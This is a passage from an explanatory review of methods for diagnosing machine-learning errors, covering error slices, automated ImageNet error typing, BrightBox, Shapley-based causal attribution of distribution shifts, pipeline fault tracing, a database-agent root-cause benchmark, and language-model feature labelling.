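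New data can reveal these false slices. If the hospital collects 100 new images for each of the 11 groups, a group with a true error rate of 10 per cent has only a 0.2 per cent chance of producing 20 or more errors, compared with 99 per cent for a group with a true rate of 30 per cent. The test works because the new images were not used to choose the groups.

Statistical corrections can also require stronger evidence when more groups are searched. Zhang and colleagues' usual test doesn't do this. It keeps the steepest trend from many short stretches of the data, some of which may contain only five regions, so chance alone could produce such a trend. They also tried a rank correlation with a correction for multiple tests and report that performance remained stable. A correction is harder to apply to clustering because it is unclear how many possible groups the program has searched.

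A test of a slice's description has to use new images that match the description, whether or not the classifier got them right. Domino's mixture model uses the true label and the prediction to assign images to slices. If it sorts the new images this way, it will again put the errors into the error slice, whose error rate will look high even if the description is wrong.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

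In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues ran such a test on descriptions that people wrote. Fifteen students with some machine learning experience looked at slices from a network that recognises objects in everyday photographs. The slices came from Domino, a similar method called PlaneSpot, or a random selection of errors. For each slice, the students saw 20 images and described a group on which they thought the network did badly.

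Johnson and colleagues then searched for other images that fitted each description. They used CLIP to rank the candidates and confirmed the matches by eye. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

The descriptions were correct 73 per cent of the time with Domino, 49 per cent with PlaneSpot and 35 per cent with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot clusters the embeddings of the network under study, while Domino uses CLIP's, so access to the network's own representation didn't lead to better descriptions here. This doesn't refute Konforti and colleagues' objection, because the study tested where the network fails, not why.

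These percentages may be too high. The images for checking came from the same collection as the slices, so some of the errors a description was based on could also have helped confirm it. The standard was also lenient for some objects, because CLIP tends to pick clear views. The network recognised broccoli in 88 per cent of the "typical" images but in only 58 per cent of all broccoli images. A description could therefore count as correct even if the network recognised broccoli in 68 per cent of the matching images, which is better than its overall accuracy on broccoli. Johnson and colleagues used the typical images for comparison because CLIP had also picked the matching images, and their main findings held when they compared against all images of the object instead.

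Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices that matched at least 15 images, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the failures from a larger group of similar images. For example, a slice could contain 20 pictures of giraffes beside zebras, most of which the network gets wrong, even though it recognises the giraffes in hundreds of similar pictures outside the slice.

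Three of the students described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 per cent of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30 per cent, all three descriptions differed. A program could test the descriptions on new images and keep those that predict a high error rate, but it would need a reliable way to identify the images that fit each one. Johnson and colleagues had to do this matching by hand, and it isn't clear exactly which images fit some descriptions, such as "far away from the camera".

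## Can each error be assigned to a known type?

Matching errors to descriptions is easier to automate if people define the types of error in advance, precisely enough for a program to apply them. This is less ambitious than discovering groups of errors without fixed categories, because the program can't find a type that nobody thought of. People use their judgment to design the categories instead of to classify each error.

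### Six checks for an ImageNet error

In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues asked a panel of experts to review the remaining errors of two of the best ImageNet classifiers. Of 676 supposed mistakes, 298 turned out to be acceptable answers, ambiguous cases or problems with the original label. The panel sorted the rest into four types. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, turned this scheme into a program and ran it on 962 models. The program tries the following explanations from the least to the most severe and stops at the first one that fits:

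1. **Overlapping classes.** ImageNet has a class called "tusker", meaning any animal with tusks, so the program accepts "tusker" for an African elephant.
2. **Missing labels.** A photograph labelled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence, so "barn" counts as correct.
3. **Fine-grained confusion.** Peychev and colleagues sorted most of the thousand classes into 161 groups that an untrained person could mix up. An error has this type if the prediction and the label are in the same group, such as a cornet and a French horn.
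4. **Out-of-vocabulary confusion.** The image shows something that has no ImageNet class, and the model picks a similar class. The program uses CLIP to find the ten most similar training images and checks whether any of them belongs to the predicted class's group. CLIP then chooses the best name for the object from a list of related words, and the error has this type if ImageNet has no class with that name.
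5. **Unusual example.** The object looks unlike most of its class. The program doesn't judge this itself but looks the image up in the experts' own list of 36.
6. **Spurious correlation.** The predicted class is absent but often appears together with something in the image. For example, a model answered "ski" for a ski mask in front of mountains. Peychev and colleagues extracted 1,019 such pairs of classes from images with several labels.

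Any error that passes all six checks counts as an unexplained model failure. Peychev and colleagues consider these errors the most serious.

### Agreement with the experts

The table compares the program with the expert panel on 378 errors made by one model, a large vision transformer. These are the model's errors that the panel had assigned to one of its four types.

| Experts' type | Errors | Same type | Different type | Left unexplained |
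|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 25 | 25 |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 54 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Unusual example | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 | 22 | 23 |

The program left 16.4 per cent of the errors unexplained and agreed with the experts on 73.1 per cent of the others. When Peychev and colleagues inspected the 85 disagreements, they clearly preferred the experts' type in 32 of them, though they were judging their own program. Some of the other disagreements arose because the program always chooses the mildest type. Results for the second model were similar, with 11.6 per cent unexplained and 74.1 per cent agreement on the rest.

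Most of the agreement comes from the most common type, "fine-grained". A program that gave this answer for all 316 errors the pipeline explained would have agreed with the experts 69 per cent of the time. The 12 matches for unusual examples add no independent support, because the pipeline took those examples from the experts' list.

The program did badly on spurious correlations, which matter most for a diagnosis. Across both models, the experts attributed 84 errors to spurious correlations and the program attributed 53, but both agreed on only 15. The experts could also be wrong, because they classified the errors by inspection. Neither they nor the program removed the suspected feature to see whether the prediction changed.

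### What changes as models improve

The program left a smaller share of errors unexplained for more accurate models. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as fast once a model's accuracy passed roughly 93 per cent, with any object in the image counted as a correct answer. For the best models, the program explained up to 85 per cent of the errors that remained after the first two checks. Models trained on larger datasets tended to have fewer unexplained errors than equally accurate models trained on smaller ones.

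Fine-grained confusion explained up to 88 per cent of a model's errors on living things and up to 50 per cent on man-made objects. The share of errors on man-made objects attributed to spurious correlations rose with model accuracy, reaching 15 per cent for the best models. That figure is doubtful because the program and the experts rarely agreed on this type.

Unexplained errors may also have fallen partly because the categories better suit the errors of very accurate models, since the experts developed the categories by studying two such models. When Peychev and colleagues applied most of the checks to ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fooled older networks, the program explained at most half of the errors even for the best models.

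### One type, several causes

The first two checks come close to finding a root cause because they trace the error to a wrong test label, and correcting the label makes the error disappear. "Fine-grained confusion" means only that the wrong answer resembles the right one. A network might call a French horn a cornet for any of the three causes that Eyuboglu and colleagues list for error slices, and the error type doesn't show which one applies. The causes are mislabelled cornets in the training set, too few pictures of French horns, and a correlation between cornets and marching bands.

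One cause can also produce several types of error. Suppose a network has learned to label snow as "husky". If it labels a malamute in the snow "husky", the program reports fine-grained confusion, because the two breeds look alike. If it labels an empty dog sled "husky", the program reports a spurious correlation, provided that sleds and huskies are on its list of pairs. The program would probably report a snowplough labelled "husky" as an unexplained failure. An engineer who reads the counts would think there were three separate problems, although all three errors have the same cause.

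The program could not separate these causes even with better categories, because it uses only the image, its labels and the predicted class. If two networks give the same wrong answer for the same image, the program assigns both errors the same type, even if one network relied on the background and the other on the animal's shape.

### BrightBox: a list of causes

BrightBox, a tool from the Polish company QED Software, sorts errors into categories that are meant to be causes. It works mostly with tables of data and needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It builds an imitation of the model from rough sets and examines the mistakes made on past cases that were processed similarly (Ślęzak, Sikora and colleagues, 2023, *BrightBox*).

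A rough set describes a category by the cases that certainly belong to it and those that possibly do, given the recorded attributes. If two patients have identical records but only one is ill, both possibly belong to the category "ill" but neither certainly does. Pawlak (1984) illustrated the idea with medical data in *Rough classification*.

Zalewska-Küpçü, Janusz and Ślęzak describe the procedure in *Diagnostic Explainability by BrightBox*. The program first sorts numerical values into ranges. It then looks for reducts, small sets of attributes that predict the model's outputs almost as well as the full set, and imitates the model by averaging the predictions from many reducts. The target is a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.9 between the imitation and the model, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If no imitation reaches 0.9, the program uses the best one it found.

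To diagnose an error, BrightBox collects all past cases that match the new case on every attribute of at least one reduct. It describes this neighbourhood by its size, the uncertainty of the predictions, and the consistency of the true labels, the model's predictions and the imitation's predictions. Janusz and Ślęzak give two example diagnoses in *KnowledgePit Meets BrightBox*. If the same mistake is frequent in the neighbourhood, the model probably never learned such cases properly. If the neighbourhood is almost empty, the model is probably facing a new situation.

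A separate classifier, trained on human-labelled examples, rates the whole model as underfitted (too simple for the data), overfitted (too closely tied to its training examples) or nearly optimal. Experts wrote the rules that combine this rating with information about the neighbourhood. One rule attributes an error to overfitting if the model is rated overfitted, the prediction had low uncertainty and the neighbourhood isn't small.

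Suppose the invented hospital keeps a table of each patient's scanner, lung shadow and age group. The healthy patient's neighbourhood might consist of several hundred ward patients with shadows, all of whom had pneumonia and were correctly diagnosed. If BrightBox had classified the model as overfitted, the rule would attribute the error to overfitting and recommend improving the training procedure. More careful training on the same patients wouldn't help, because they include no healthy people from the ward. Her neighbourhood doesn't include any either, so comparing her with past cases can't reveal that they are missing from the training set.

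There is little public evidence on how often BrightBox names the right cause of an error, and none of the figures below measures this. Ślęzak and colleagues state in their abstract that experiments on real data confirmed that its insights were valid, but they give no figures there. Janusz and Ślęzak report a rank correlation of about 0.7 between the feature importances estimated by BrightBox and those of a model from a data science competition. Biczyk and Wawrowski, in *Towards automated detection of adversarial attacks on tabular data*, used eight of BrightBox's measures to detect deliberately manipulated inputs in 22 datasets. Depending on the attack, the distributions of the measures changed significantly in 79 to 88 per cent of comparisons. But the attacks had lowered the models' typical accuracy from above 0.8 to about 0.2 or less, and several of the measures use the true labels, so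 these changes were to be expected.

The list of causes is also hard for outsiders to examine. Slezak (2022), in *Rough Sets in Industry Part 2*, calls the error taxonomy proprietary. A US patent application by QED Software names some possible causes, including wrong training labels, faulty sensors, changed external conditions and deliberate attacks. The examiner initially rejected the application, objecting that "what counts as a cause of mistake is unclear" (Prosecution Insights, *Explanation of a Cause of a Mistake in a Machine Learning Model*, 2026). This is a legal objection to the wording of the claims, and the company can still respond, but a scientific test of the diagnoses would also need a definition of what counts as a cause.

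In *Explainable Debugger for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, Rasouli and Yu propose a way to test whether a neighbourhood of training examples influenced an error. They select examples whose features contributed to the model's output in a similar way, change their labels and retrain the model. If the error disappears, the neighbourhood influenced it. The original labels may still all be correct, as they were for the children in Koh and Liang's readmission study, and Rasouli and Yu leave the developer to work out what is wrong.

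### Learning the types from the errors

Experts don't have to write the rules themselves. In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) chose only the properties that a rule could use, such as words in the question or objects in the picture, and let a program learn which combinations predict failure. The program kept a rule only if at least 60 per cent of the matching examples in a held-out tenth of the data were errors.

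The program found 404 rules for ViLBERT, which answers questions about pictures, and these covered 14.1 per cent of its errors. It found 81 rules for RoBERTa, which answered common-sense questions, and these covered 60.8 per cent of its errors. For example, ViLBERT was wrong on 82.7 per cent of "what" questions that mentioned letters.

The rules predict errors, but people had to read the examples to find the reasons. Gao and colleagues concluded that ViLBERT couldn't read text in pictures. Other rules picked out questions about where something is, for which the scoring was often at fault. For example, "field" was marked wrong as the location of some boys playing football because the expected answer was "soccer field". A rule for RoBERTa covered questions whose answer was an American state, and Gao and colleagues attributed these errors to a gap in the model's knowledge. In their example,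 RoBERTa chose Kansas City instead of Texas as the home of America's most famous barbecue restaurants, an answer many Americans would accept.

Gao and colleagues tested the diagnosis about reading by sending the questions that matched 40 of the rules to M4C, a model built to read text in pictures. These questions made up 3.86 per cent of the test, and redirecting them raised the overall score from 69.64 to 69.82, which amounts to a gain of almost 5 points on the redirected questions. M4C scored only 55.28 on the full test, so sending it random questions would probably have lowered the overall score. The result therefore supports the diagnosis, at least for the redirected questions as a group.

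### Correcting an error by its type

A program can also act on a type without knowing the true label. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) sort errors by their consequences. They call confusing two kinds of harmless mole a "human-like" error, and confusing a harmless mole with a cancer a "non-human" one. They accept that people make some "non-human" errors too.

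The pipeline adds two small classifiers to an image network. Both use only the network's class probabilities. One predicts whether the network's answer is wrong, and the other predicts which type of error it would be. If they predict a non-human error, the program switches to the most probable class in the opposite category, for example from harmless to cancerous. Suppose the network gives a harmless mole 45 per cent and melanoma, a skin cancer, 40 per cent. If the classifiers predict a non-human error, the answer becomes melanoma.

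Non-human errors fell from 1,843 to 1,702 on photographs of cats and dogs, from 220 to 145 on skin lesions, and from 191 to 167 on prostate tissue. The errors on cats and dogs consisted of confusing the two species. The next table splits the medical errors by direction.

| Data | Benign called malignant, before | After | Malignant called benign, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 153 | 75 | 67 | 70 |
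| Prostate tissue | 55 | 52 | 136 | 115 |

On skin lesions, the pipeline reduced what the paper calls dangerous errors by 34 per cent. The whole reduction came from fewer false alarms, while missed cancers, which are usually more dangerous, rose by three. Requiring a higher score before the network classifies a lesion as malignant might have had much the same effect, but the paper doesn't test this. It reports that the pipeline was right 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85.5 per cent for the original network and 89.4 per cent for an ordinary network trained only to separate benign from malignant lesions.

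Detecting the errors was the weakest step on the medical images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the error detector scored 0.42 on skin lesions and 0.09 on prostate tissue, while the scores for identifying the type of error were 0.70 and 0.84, respectively. On the animal images, the scores were 0.32 for detection and 0.26 for identifying the type.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that types based on outcomes don't capture how a network reached its decision, such as whether it relied on texture or shape. This also limits which errors the pipeline can correct. The invented hospital's network gives identical probabilities to the healthy patient and the ill patient whose X-ray has the same features, so the pipeline can't correct the healthy patient's diagnosis without making the ill patient's wrong.

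## Can a causal model say what made predictions go wrong?

The network treats the two ward patients identically, so the reason it is right about only one of them lies outside the network. The outpatient scanner's breakdown sent healthy people to a ward where the "P" had always coincided with pneumonia. Feature attributions such as SHAP can show that the output depends on the "P", but neither the network nor the X-ray contains any information about the breakdown, so finding it requires a model of how the data arise.

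### Dividing a drop in accuracy

A causal graph is such a model. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and a variable's parents are the ones with arrows pointing to it. Each variable also has a mechanism, which gives its probabilities for any values of its parents. The probability of a whole record is the product of these:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\prod_{j=1}^{m} P\big(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j\big)$$

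A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A causal graph represents this shift as a change in one or more mechanisms, so a program can calculate how accurate the model would be if only some of those mechanisms had changed.

Suppose half of the invented hospital's outpatients are now X-rayed on the ward, and the classifier returns "pneumonia" exactly when it finds a "P". The ward's share of images rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The share of ward patients who have pneumonia falls from 100 to 40 per cent, while the rate among the remaining outpatients stays at 10 per cent.

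| What changes | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 |
| Only the ward's share of images | 96 |
| Only the illness rate on the ward | 80 |
| Both | 60 |

Accuracy falls by 32 points, but each factor's contribution depends on which one changes first. If the ward's share changes first, accuracy rises by 4 points, and the new illness rate then lowers it by 36. If the illness rate changes first, accuracy falls by 12 points, and the change in the ward's share then lowers it by another 20.

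The Shapley value averages over all possible orders. If $C$ is a set of $n$ factors and $v(S)$ is the change in accuracy when only the factors in $S$ have changed, then factor $d$ receives

$$\phi_d = \sum_{S \subseteq C\setminus\{d\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{d\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The ward's share therefore receives $(4-20)/2 = -8$ points and the illness rate receives $(-36-12)/2 = -24$. The values always add up to the total change. The ward's share gets a negative value, even though its change alone would have raised accuracy, because a busier ward leads to more errors once some of its patients are healthy.

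### Estimating conditions that never occurred

The middle rows of the table describe situations the hospital never observed, so a program has to estimate them. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) do this by reweighting the old data. If 10 per cent of the old patients and 30 per cent of the new ones are over 80, each old patient over 80 counts three times as much as before. For more complicated differences, they train classifiers to tell old records from new ones and calculate the weights from the classifiers' probabilities. They then measure the model's performance under each combination of old and new mechanisms and compute the Shapley values.

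On artificial data with five variables and known shifts, the method attributed the changes in accuracy to the right mechanisms. A more realistic test used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on patients from the American Midwest and applied to patients from the South. Zhang and colleagues had removed many older patients from the training data, so they knew one reason the model did worse in the South. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5 per cent of the rise to age.

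They then added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, which reduced the performance gap by 36.6 per cent. This worked better than adding the 250 available patients from the South or training on those alone. The result supports the diagnosis, but adding equally many younger patients as a control would have shown how much of the gain came from extra data. They had not planted a cause for the rest of the gap, so the test doesn't show whether the method divided it correctly.

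The reweighting requires the old data to contain examples of every kind of case in the new data. The hypothetical hospital's training set has no healthy ward patients, and reweighting cannot add them, so the method would fail on the error the hospital most needs to explain.

Medical images add another difficulty because each contains far more information than a row in a table. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to networks that outline brain lesions in patients with multiple sclerosis, in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*. They used scans of 53 patients from four centres, outlined by seven annotators. When they tested a network against a different annotator's outlines, the method attributed an average loss in overlap of 7.4 per cent to annotation and 1.6 per cent to the scans. When they tested it at a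 new centre, the method attributed 6.5 per cent to the scans and 2.6 per cent to annotation.

In both cases, the larger share of the attribution went to the factor Gordaliza and colleagues had meant to change, but the standard deviations were between 5.8 and 9.1 percentage points, so the averages are a poor guide to any single comparison. They suggest that some of the remaining attribution reflects real differences they couldn't remove, such as annotators having outlined different cases, and they recommend synthetic tests with a known answer.

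### The direction of the arrows

The worked example used the wrong graph. It treated illness as depending on where a patient has an X-ray, but the original ward patients were there because they were ill. If the arrow runs from illness to location instead, the two mechanisms are the overall illness rate and the way patients are assigned to scanners. The illness rate is 28 per cent both before and after the breakdown, so the entire loss of 32 points is attributed to the assignment of patients. This leads to the broken scanner, rather than to the two separate problems suggested by the wrong graph.

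The drop in accuracy is the same under both graphs, so it can't show which one is right. Zhang and colleagues make this point with a linear model, $f(x)=\phi x$. In one scenario, the label $Y$ affects the input $X$ and the average label shifts from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. In the other, $X$ affects $Y$ and the average input shifts by the same amount. The average squared error changes by

$$(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$$

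in both scenarios, although the correct attribution is to the label in one and to the input in the other. They also ran their method with a reversed arrow on data in which only the relationship between input and label had changed. The correct graph gave the input a value of zero, while the reversed graph divided the change between two mechanisms.

Some methods require less causal knowledge. *ShapShift* (2026) describes one that divides a drop in performance into the part due to a change in the inputs and the part due to a change in how labels depend on them. This avoids drawing a full causal graph but gives a less specific diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues' own analysis of tissue images from five hospitals used only these two factors and attributed most of the drop to the images. An engineer would still have to find out whether the stain, the scanner or the patients caused it.

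### Learning the graph from data

*Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-RCA, a method meant to explain a single unusually large error in a numerical forecast without a hand-drawn causal graph. It treats the forecast error as one more variable, alongside the inputs and the true value of the target. A causal-discovery algorithm then searches past records for variables that still depend on each other after it accounts for the rest. In time series, it can also use the fact that causes come before their effects.

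The program next fits an equation for each variable:

$$X_p = g_p\big(\text{parents of } X_p\big) + N_p$$

The noise $N_p$ is the part of $X_p$ that its parents don't explain. To diagnose an error $r^*$, the program calculates every variable's noise at that moment. It then redraws the noise for a set of variables $U$ at random, keeps the rest at their actual values and simulates the forecast error $r$ many times. The score is

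$$S(r^*\mid U) = -\log P\big(\tau(r) \geq \tau(r^*)\big)$$

where $\tau$ measures how extreme an error is, for example by its distance from the average. If the program redraws nothing, every simulation reproduces the real error and the score is 0. If redrawing one variable's noise makes such an error a one-in-a-thousand event, the score rises to 6.9, which suggests that the variable's unusual value contributed a lot. CD-RCA uses this score in place of accuracy to calculate each variable's Shapley value.

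In the main simulation, an input $X_1$ affected another input, $X_2$, which affected the target. The noise in each variable normally lay between 0 and 1, but Yokoyama and colleagues added 20 to $X_1$ and examined the resulting forecast error. They repeated this for 50 errors. CD-RCA gave $X_1$ the highest attribution. Five other methods, including LIME and a version of integrated gradients, almost never did, and most of them ranked $X_2$ highest instead.

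The other methods had good reason to choose $X_2$, because $X_2$ alone is enough to predict the target. They measured what the prediction depended on, while the test scored them on finding where the disturbance began. The predictor could also be a root cause. The equations linking the variables hadn't changed, so a predictor that had learned them exactly shouldn't have made a large error when given the extreme value of $X_2$. CD-RCA can't recommend a better predictor, because it treats the way errors arise from the variables as fixed.

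Yokoyama and colleagues ran further simulations that showed when the Shapley calculation fails. They supplied the true graph and explained unusual values of an ordinary variable instead of forecast errors. Accuracy was low when the disturbance was smaller than the average noise (0.5) and when the disturbed variable had almost no effect on the target, although in the second case the variable can't have done much to make the target unusual. A more worrying failure occurred when they disturbed $X_2$ and also strengthened the link from $X_1$ to $X_2$. If the disturbance was no larger than the strength of that link, the method tended to choose $X_1$ instead.

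They also tested wrong graphs by adding one, two or three false arrows. Accuracy was 99 per cent for a disturbance of 0.9 and about 66 per cent for one of 0.5, regardless of the number of false arrows. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because all the true arrows were still there and the fitted equations could give the false ones almost no weight. Removing or reversing a true arrow would have been a harder test.

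Yokoyama and colleagues forecast the flow of water into the Taisetsu Dam in Japan and used CD-RCA to diagnose the five largest errors. It gave the highest attributions to soil moisture at two points upstream. The researchers consider this consistent with the geography, but the true causes are unknown. Ranking the variables by how far they were from their averages identified the same two points without a causal graph.

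### Causes that nobody measured

CD-RCA also assumes no hidden common causes. Suppose melting snow raises both soil moisture and the river, the forecast misses the extra water, and nobody measures the snow. The algorithm may then draw an arrow from soil moisture to the forecast error. CD-RCA would attribute the error to the soil, although drier soil might not have prevented it. Yokoyama and colleagues propose using a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden causes, but they didn't test one.

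A missing variable can weaken a diagnosis even if it affects only one measured variable. Its influence then appears as noise in that variable, so the method identifies the right variable but not the cause. For example, a faulty rain gauge would appear as unusual rainfall unless the records also included the gauge's condition.

Zhang and colleagues assume that all variables in the system are observed and that the mechanisms shift independently. In the worked example with the wrong graph, a single breakdown changed both factors. Because the graph had no variable for the breakdown, a program would report two contributions without showing that they had the same cause. For an image classifier, the missing variables could include the scanner's grain or anything else nobody recorded.

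### Causes or correlates of low accuracy?

Another approach learns from many models which conditions are associated with poor results. *Model-Driven Root Cause Analysis for Trustworthy AI* (2025), published by a software engineering group at the University of Göttingen, describes a framework built from 81,000 training runs of decision trees, covering 270 datasets with 300 training configurations each. The framework predicts accuracy with an Explainable Boosting Machine. This model adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus some interactions between factors, so a reader can see how much each factor contributed to the prediction.

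The predictions were off by 0.03 on average and explained 90 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The paper argues that this precision ensures the attributions reflect "genuine performance determinants". But accurate prediction doesn't establish a cause, as the hospital's "P" shows.

The evidence is better for the training settings than for the properties of the data. The researchers tried different settings on the same datasets, so they could observe what happened when a setting changed, but they didn't vary the datasets' properties in the same way. If datasets with rare classes also tend to have unreliable labels, the framework could attribute low accuracy to the rare classes when the unreliable labels caused it. There were also only 270 datasets for comparing these properties, regardless of how many runs each one produced.

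The validation doesn't settle this either. The researchers examined the attributions for five successful and five unsuccessful pipelines and found that severe class imbalance and harmful interactions dominated the failures. These explanations are plausible, but the check was observational. A direct test would be to make one class rarer in a balanced dataset without changing the total number of examples, retrain the tree, and check whether accuracy falls by the predicted amount.

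### Faults upstream of the model

The causal graph is easier to establish for a data pipeline, the chain of programs that collects records, joins tables and computes a model's inputs, because the code specifies which values depend on which. A failure in the pipeline can change a prediction even if the model and the world stay the same.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes connecting such graphs at three levels. If a company's ranking of promotions suddenly changed, a program would first look for the responsible subsystem, such as the data pipeline. It would then search that subsystem for a faulty component, such as a failed job or a stale table. If the change were already present where data enter the pipeline, the program would check whether something outside the company, such as a service outage, could explain it.

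One possible result is "cannot determine", which applies when no known outside factor explains the change and a hidden cause remains possible. This is useful because Shapley values always divide the whole change among the listed factors, even when the true cause isn't listed. The paper is a proposal with a research agenda, so it offers no evidence of how often the maps would lead to the right answer.

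The same researchers later tested a way to measure the damage from pipeline faults, in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026). They studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because the pipeline fails to match customers to their listening records and fills in zeros, which doesn't affect whether they leave.

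A method that assumes the wrong explanation can give a very inaccurate estimate of the model's current performance. Reweighting the old data assumes that customers changed. Its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.01 when customers had changed, but by 0.16 when records were missing. Optimal transport, which here assumes that only the recorded inputs changed, was off by 0.41 when customers had changed and by 0.05 when records were missing.

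Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known labels. They apply the known faults to the data, then reweight the data to resemble the current customers, using only features that the faults didn't affect. To estimate the benefit of repairing one fault, they compare the model's performance with and without it, keeping all other current conditions the same.

This comparison fits the definition of a root cause better than a Shapley value does. In the table for the invented hospital, restoring only the ward's old share of images would raise accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent. This gain of 20 points is larger than the factor's Shapley value of 8 because the Shapley calculation also counts the case where every ward patient is ill.

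With missing data in the streaming example, the estimated gain in F1 from a repair was off by 1.6 percentage points on average. The average error was 2.4 points without the adjustment for current customers and 3.3 points for an estimate that assumed repairs never help. In a simulated twelve-week deployment with five planted faults, the most conspicuous fault wasn't always the most damaging. In week 6, many customer profiles were missing, but restoring them would have helped little. In week 12, updating stale activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

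The main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified every planted fault, so they tested whether software can estimate the effect of a known fault, not whether it can find one. The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8 that the planted faults didn't cause. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled, but Leest and colleagues couldn't establish why.

### Finding the fault in a pipeline

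Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, test the search for root causes. Their benchmark contains 83 working data environments and 21 ways to break them, such as duplicating records or renaming a column. A program extracts a dependency graph from the database and its code, inserts one fault and runs the pipeline again to record what goes wrong. This provides a known root cause and a path of evidence that leads to it, without a person labelling either.

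In one example, a revenue report shows $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message, because a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Kwok and colleagues gave such problems to database agents, which are language models that can run queries and inspect tables, code and logs. An agent must name the faulty object, and the benchmark separately records whether the agent inspected at least half of the objects on the evidence path.

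The main comparison used 64 tasks, each attempted twice, from 13 environments. Seven commercial models found the root cause 48 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 20 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The setting was favourable in some respects, because each task had a single fault and the agents could trace the dependencies. Missing values and renamed columns were difficult for all the models, while stronger models did better on duplicate records and incorrect joins. Accuracy fell towards zero when the fault was five steps away from the symptom, although few tasks had a fault that far away.

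On average, a model had inspected too little evidence for 18 per cent of its correct answers. For example, an agent that reads only the revenue report and the build log might guess the exchange-rate table correctly. This measure is limited because an agent can open a table without using what it finds. The benchmark also accepts only one path of evidence per task, and in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold.

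All 75 unsupported correct answers came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message. In tasks where a value was wrong without any message, the agents made 105 correct diagnoses and had inspected enough evidence for each. Withholding the logs barely changed the results, but when Kwok and colleagues also replaced the precise description of the symptom with a generic one, both accuracy and unsupported correct answers fell. Some of the correct answers therefore probably came from clues in the wording of the symptom, such as the name of a missing column.

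## Can a language model do the diagnosing?

Kwok and colleagues could grade their database agents because they had inserted every fault themselves. Developers also use language models to diagnose systems in which nobody planted the fault. Some of these models label what happens inside a neural network, and others read the record of a task that an AI agent failed. A person used to do both jobs, turning raw output into a statement of what went wrong, so a language model that takes them over needs as much checking as that person did.

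### Describing, predicting and scoring

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. Researchers try to break these lists down into features, each of which should respond to a single property of the text. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives as examples a feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that is active on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding features, typically produce between 16,384 and 262,144 of them, far too many for people to name by hand.

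Language models therefore name them in a loop. One model, the explainer, reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "city names". Another, the simulator, sees only the description and a new text, and predicts how active the feature will be at each token. A program then compares the predictions with the real values. If $a_v(x,t)$ is the activity of feature $v$ at token $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat a(x,t,E)$ is the prediction from description $E$, the best description is

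$$E^* = \arg\max_E \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\operatorname{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,t),\; \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\Big]$$

which is the one whose predictions correlate best with the real activity, averaged over many texts.

Suppose a feature has activities of 4, 0, 0 and 2 on the four words "Tokyo lies in Japan". Given the description "city names", the simulator predicts 1, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.87 with the real values. Given "names of places", it predicts 1, 0, 0 and 1, which has a correlation of 0.90. The broader description scores higher, but the program would need many more texts to separate the two reliably.

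The loop works in much the same way as Schirris and colleagues' prediction test for the cancer model and has the same limitation, because a description can predict activity without identifying what causes it. Even when a feature's description is accurate, diagnosing an error still requires someone to switch the feature off and check whether the error disappears.

The loop also depends on texts that already exist. MAIA, a system for image networks published in 2024, instead gave a vision-language model the tools to run its own experiments. For example, it could generate a picture of a dog, edit out the collar, and measure how the response of one part of the network changed. It could then revise its description of that part and test it again. MAIA's developers also used it to look for spurious features and inputs a classifier would probably get wrong. According to Kim and colleagues, more recent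 systems also test hypotheses repeatedly, but a language model still makes the final judgment, and its mistakes can go unnoticed.

### Models that explain their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a feature's description directly rather than search for one. The explainer model receives a feature in place of a word in its input and learns to reproduce the feature's label from Neuronpedia, a public database whose labels also came from a language model.

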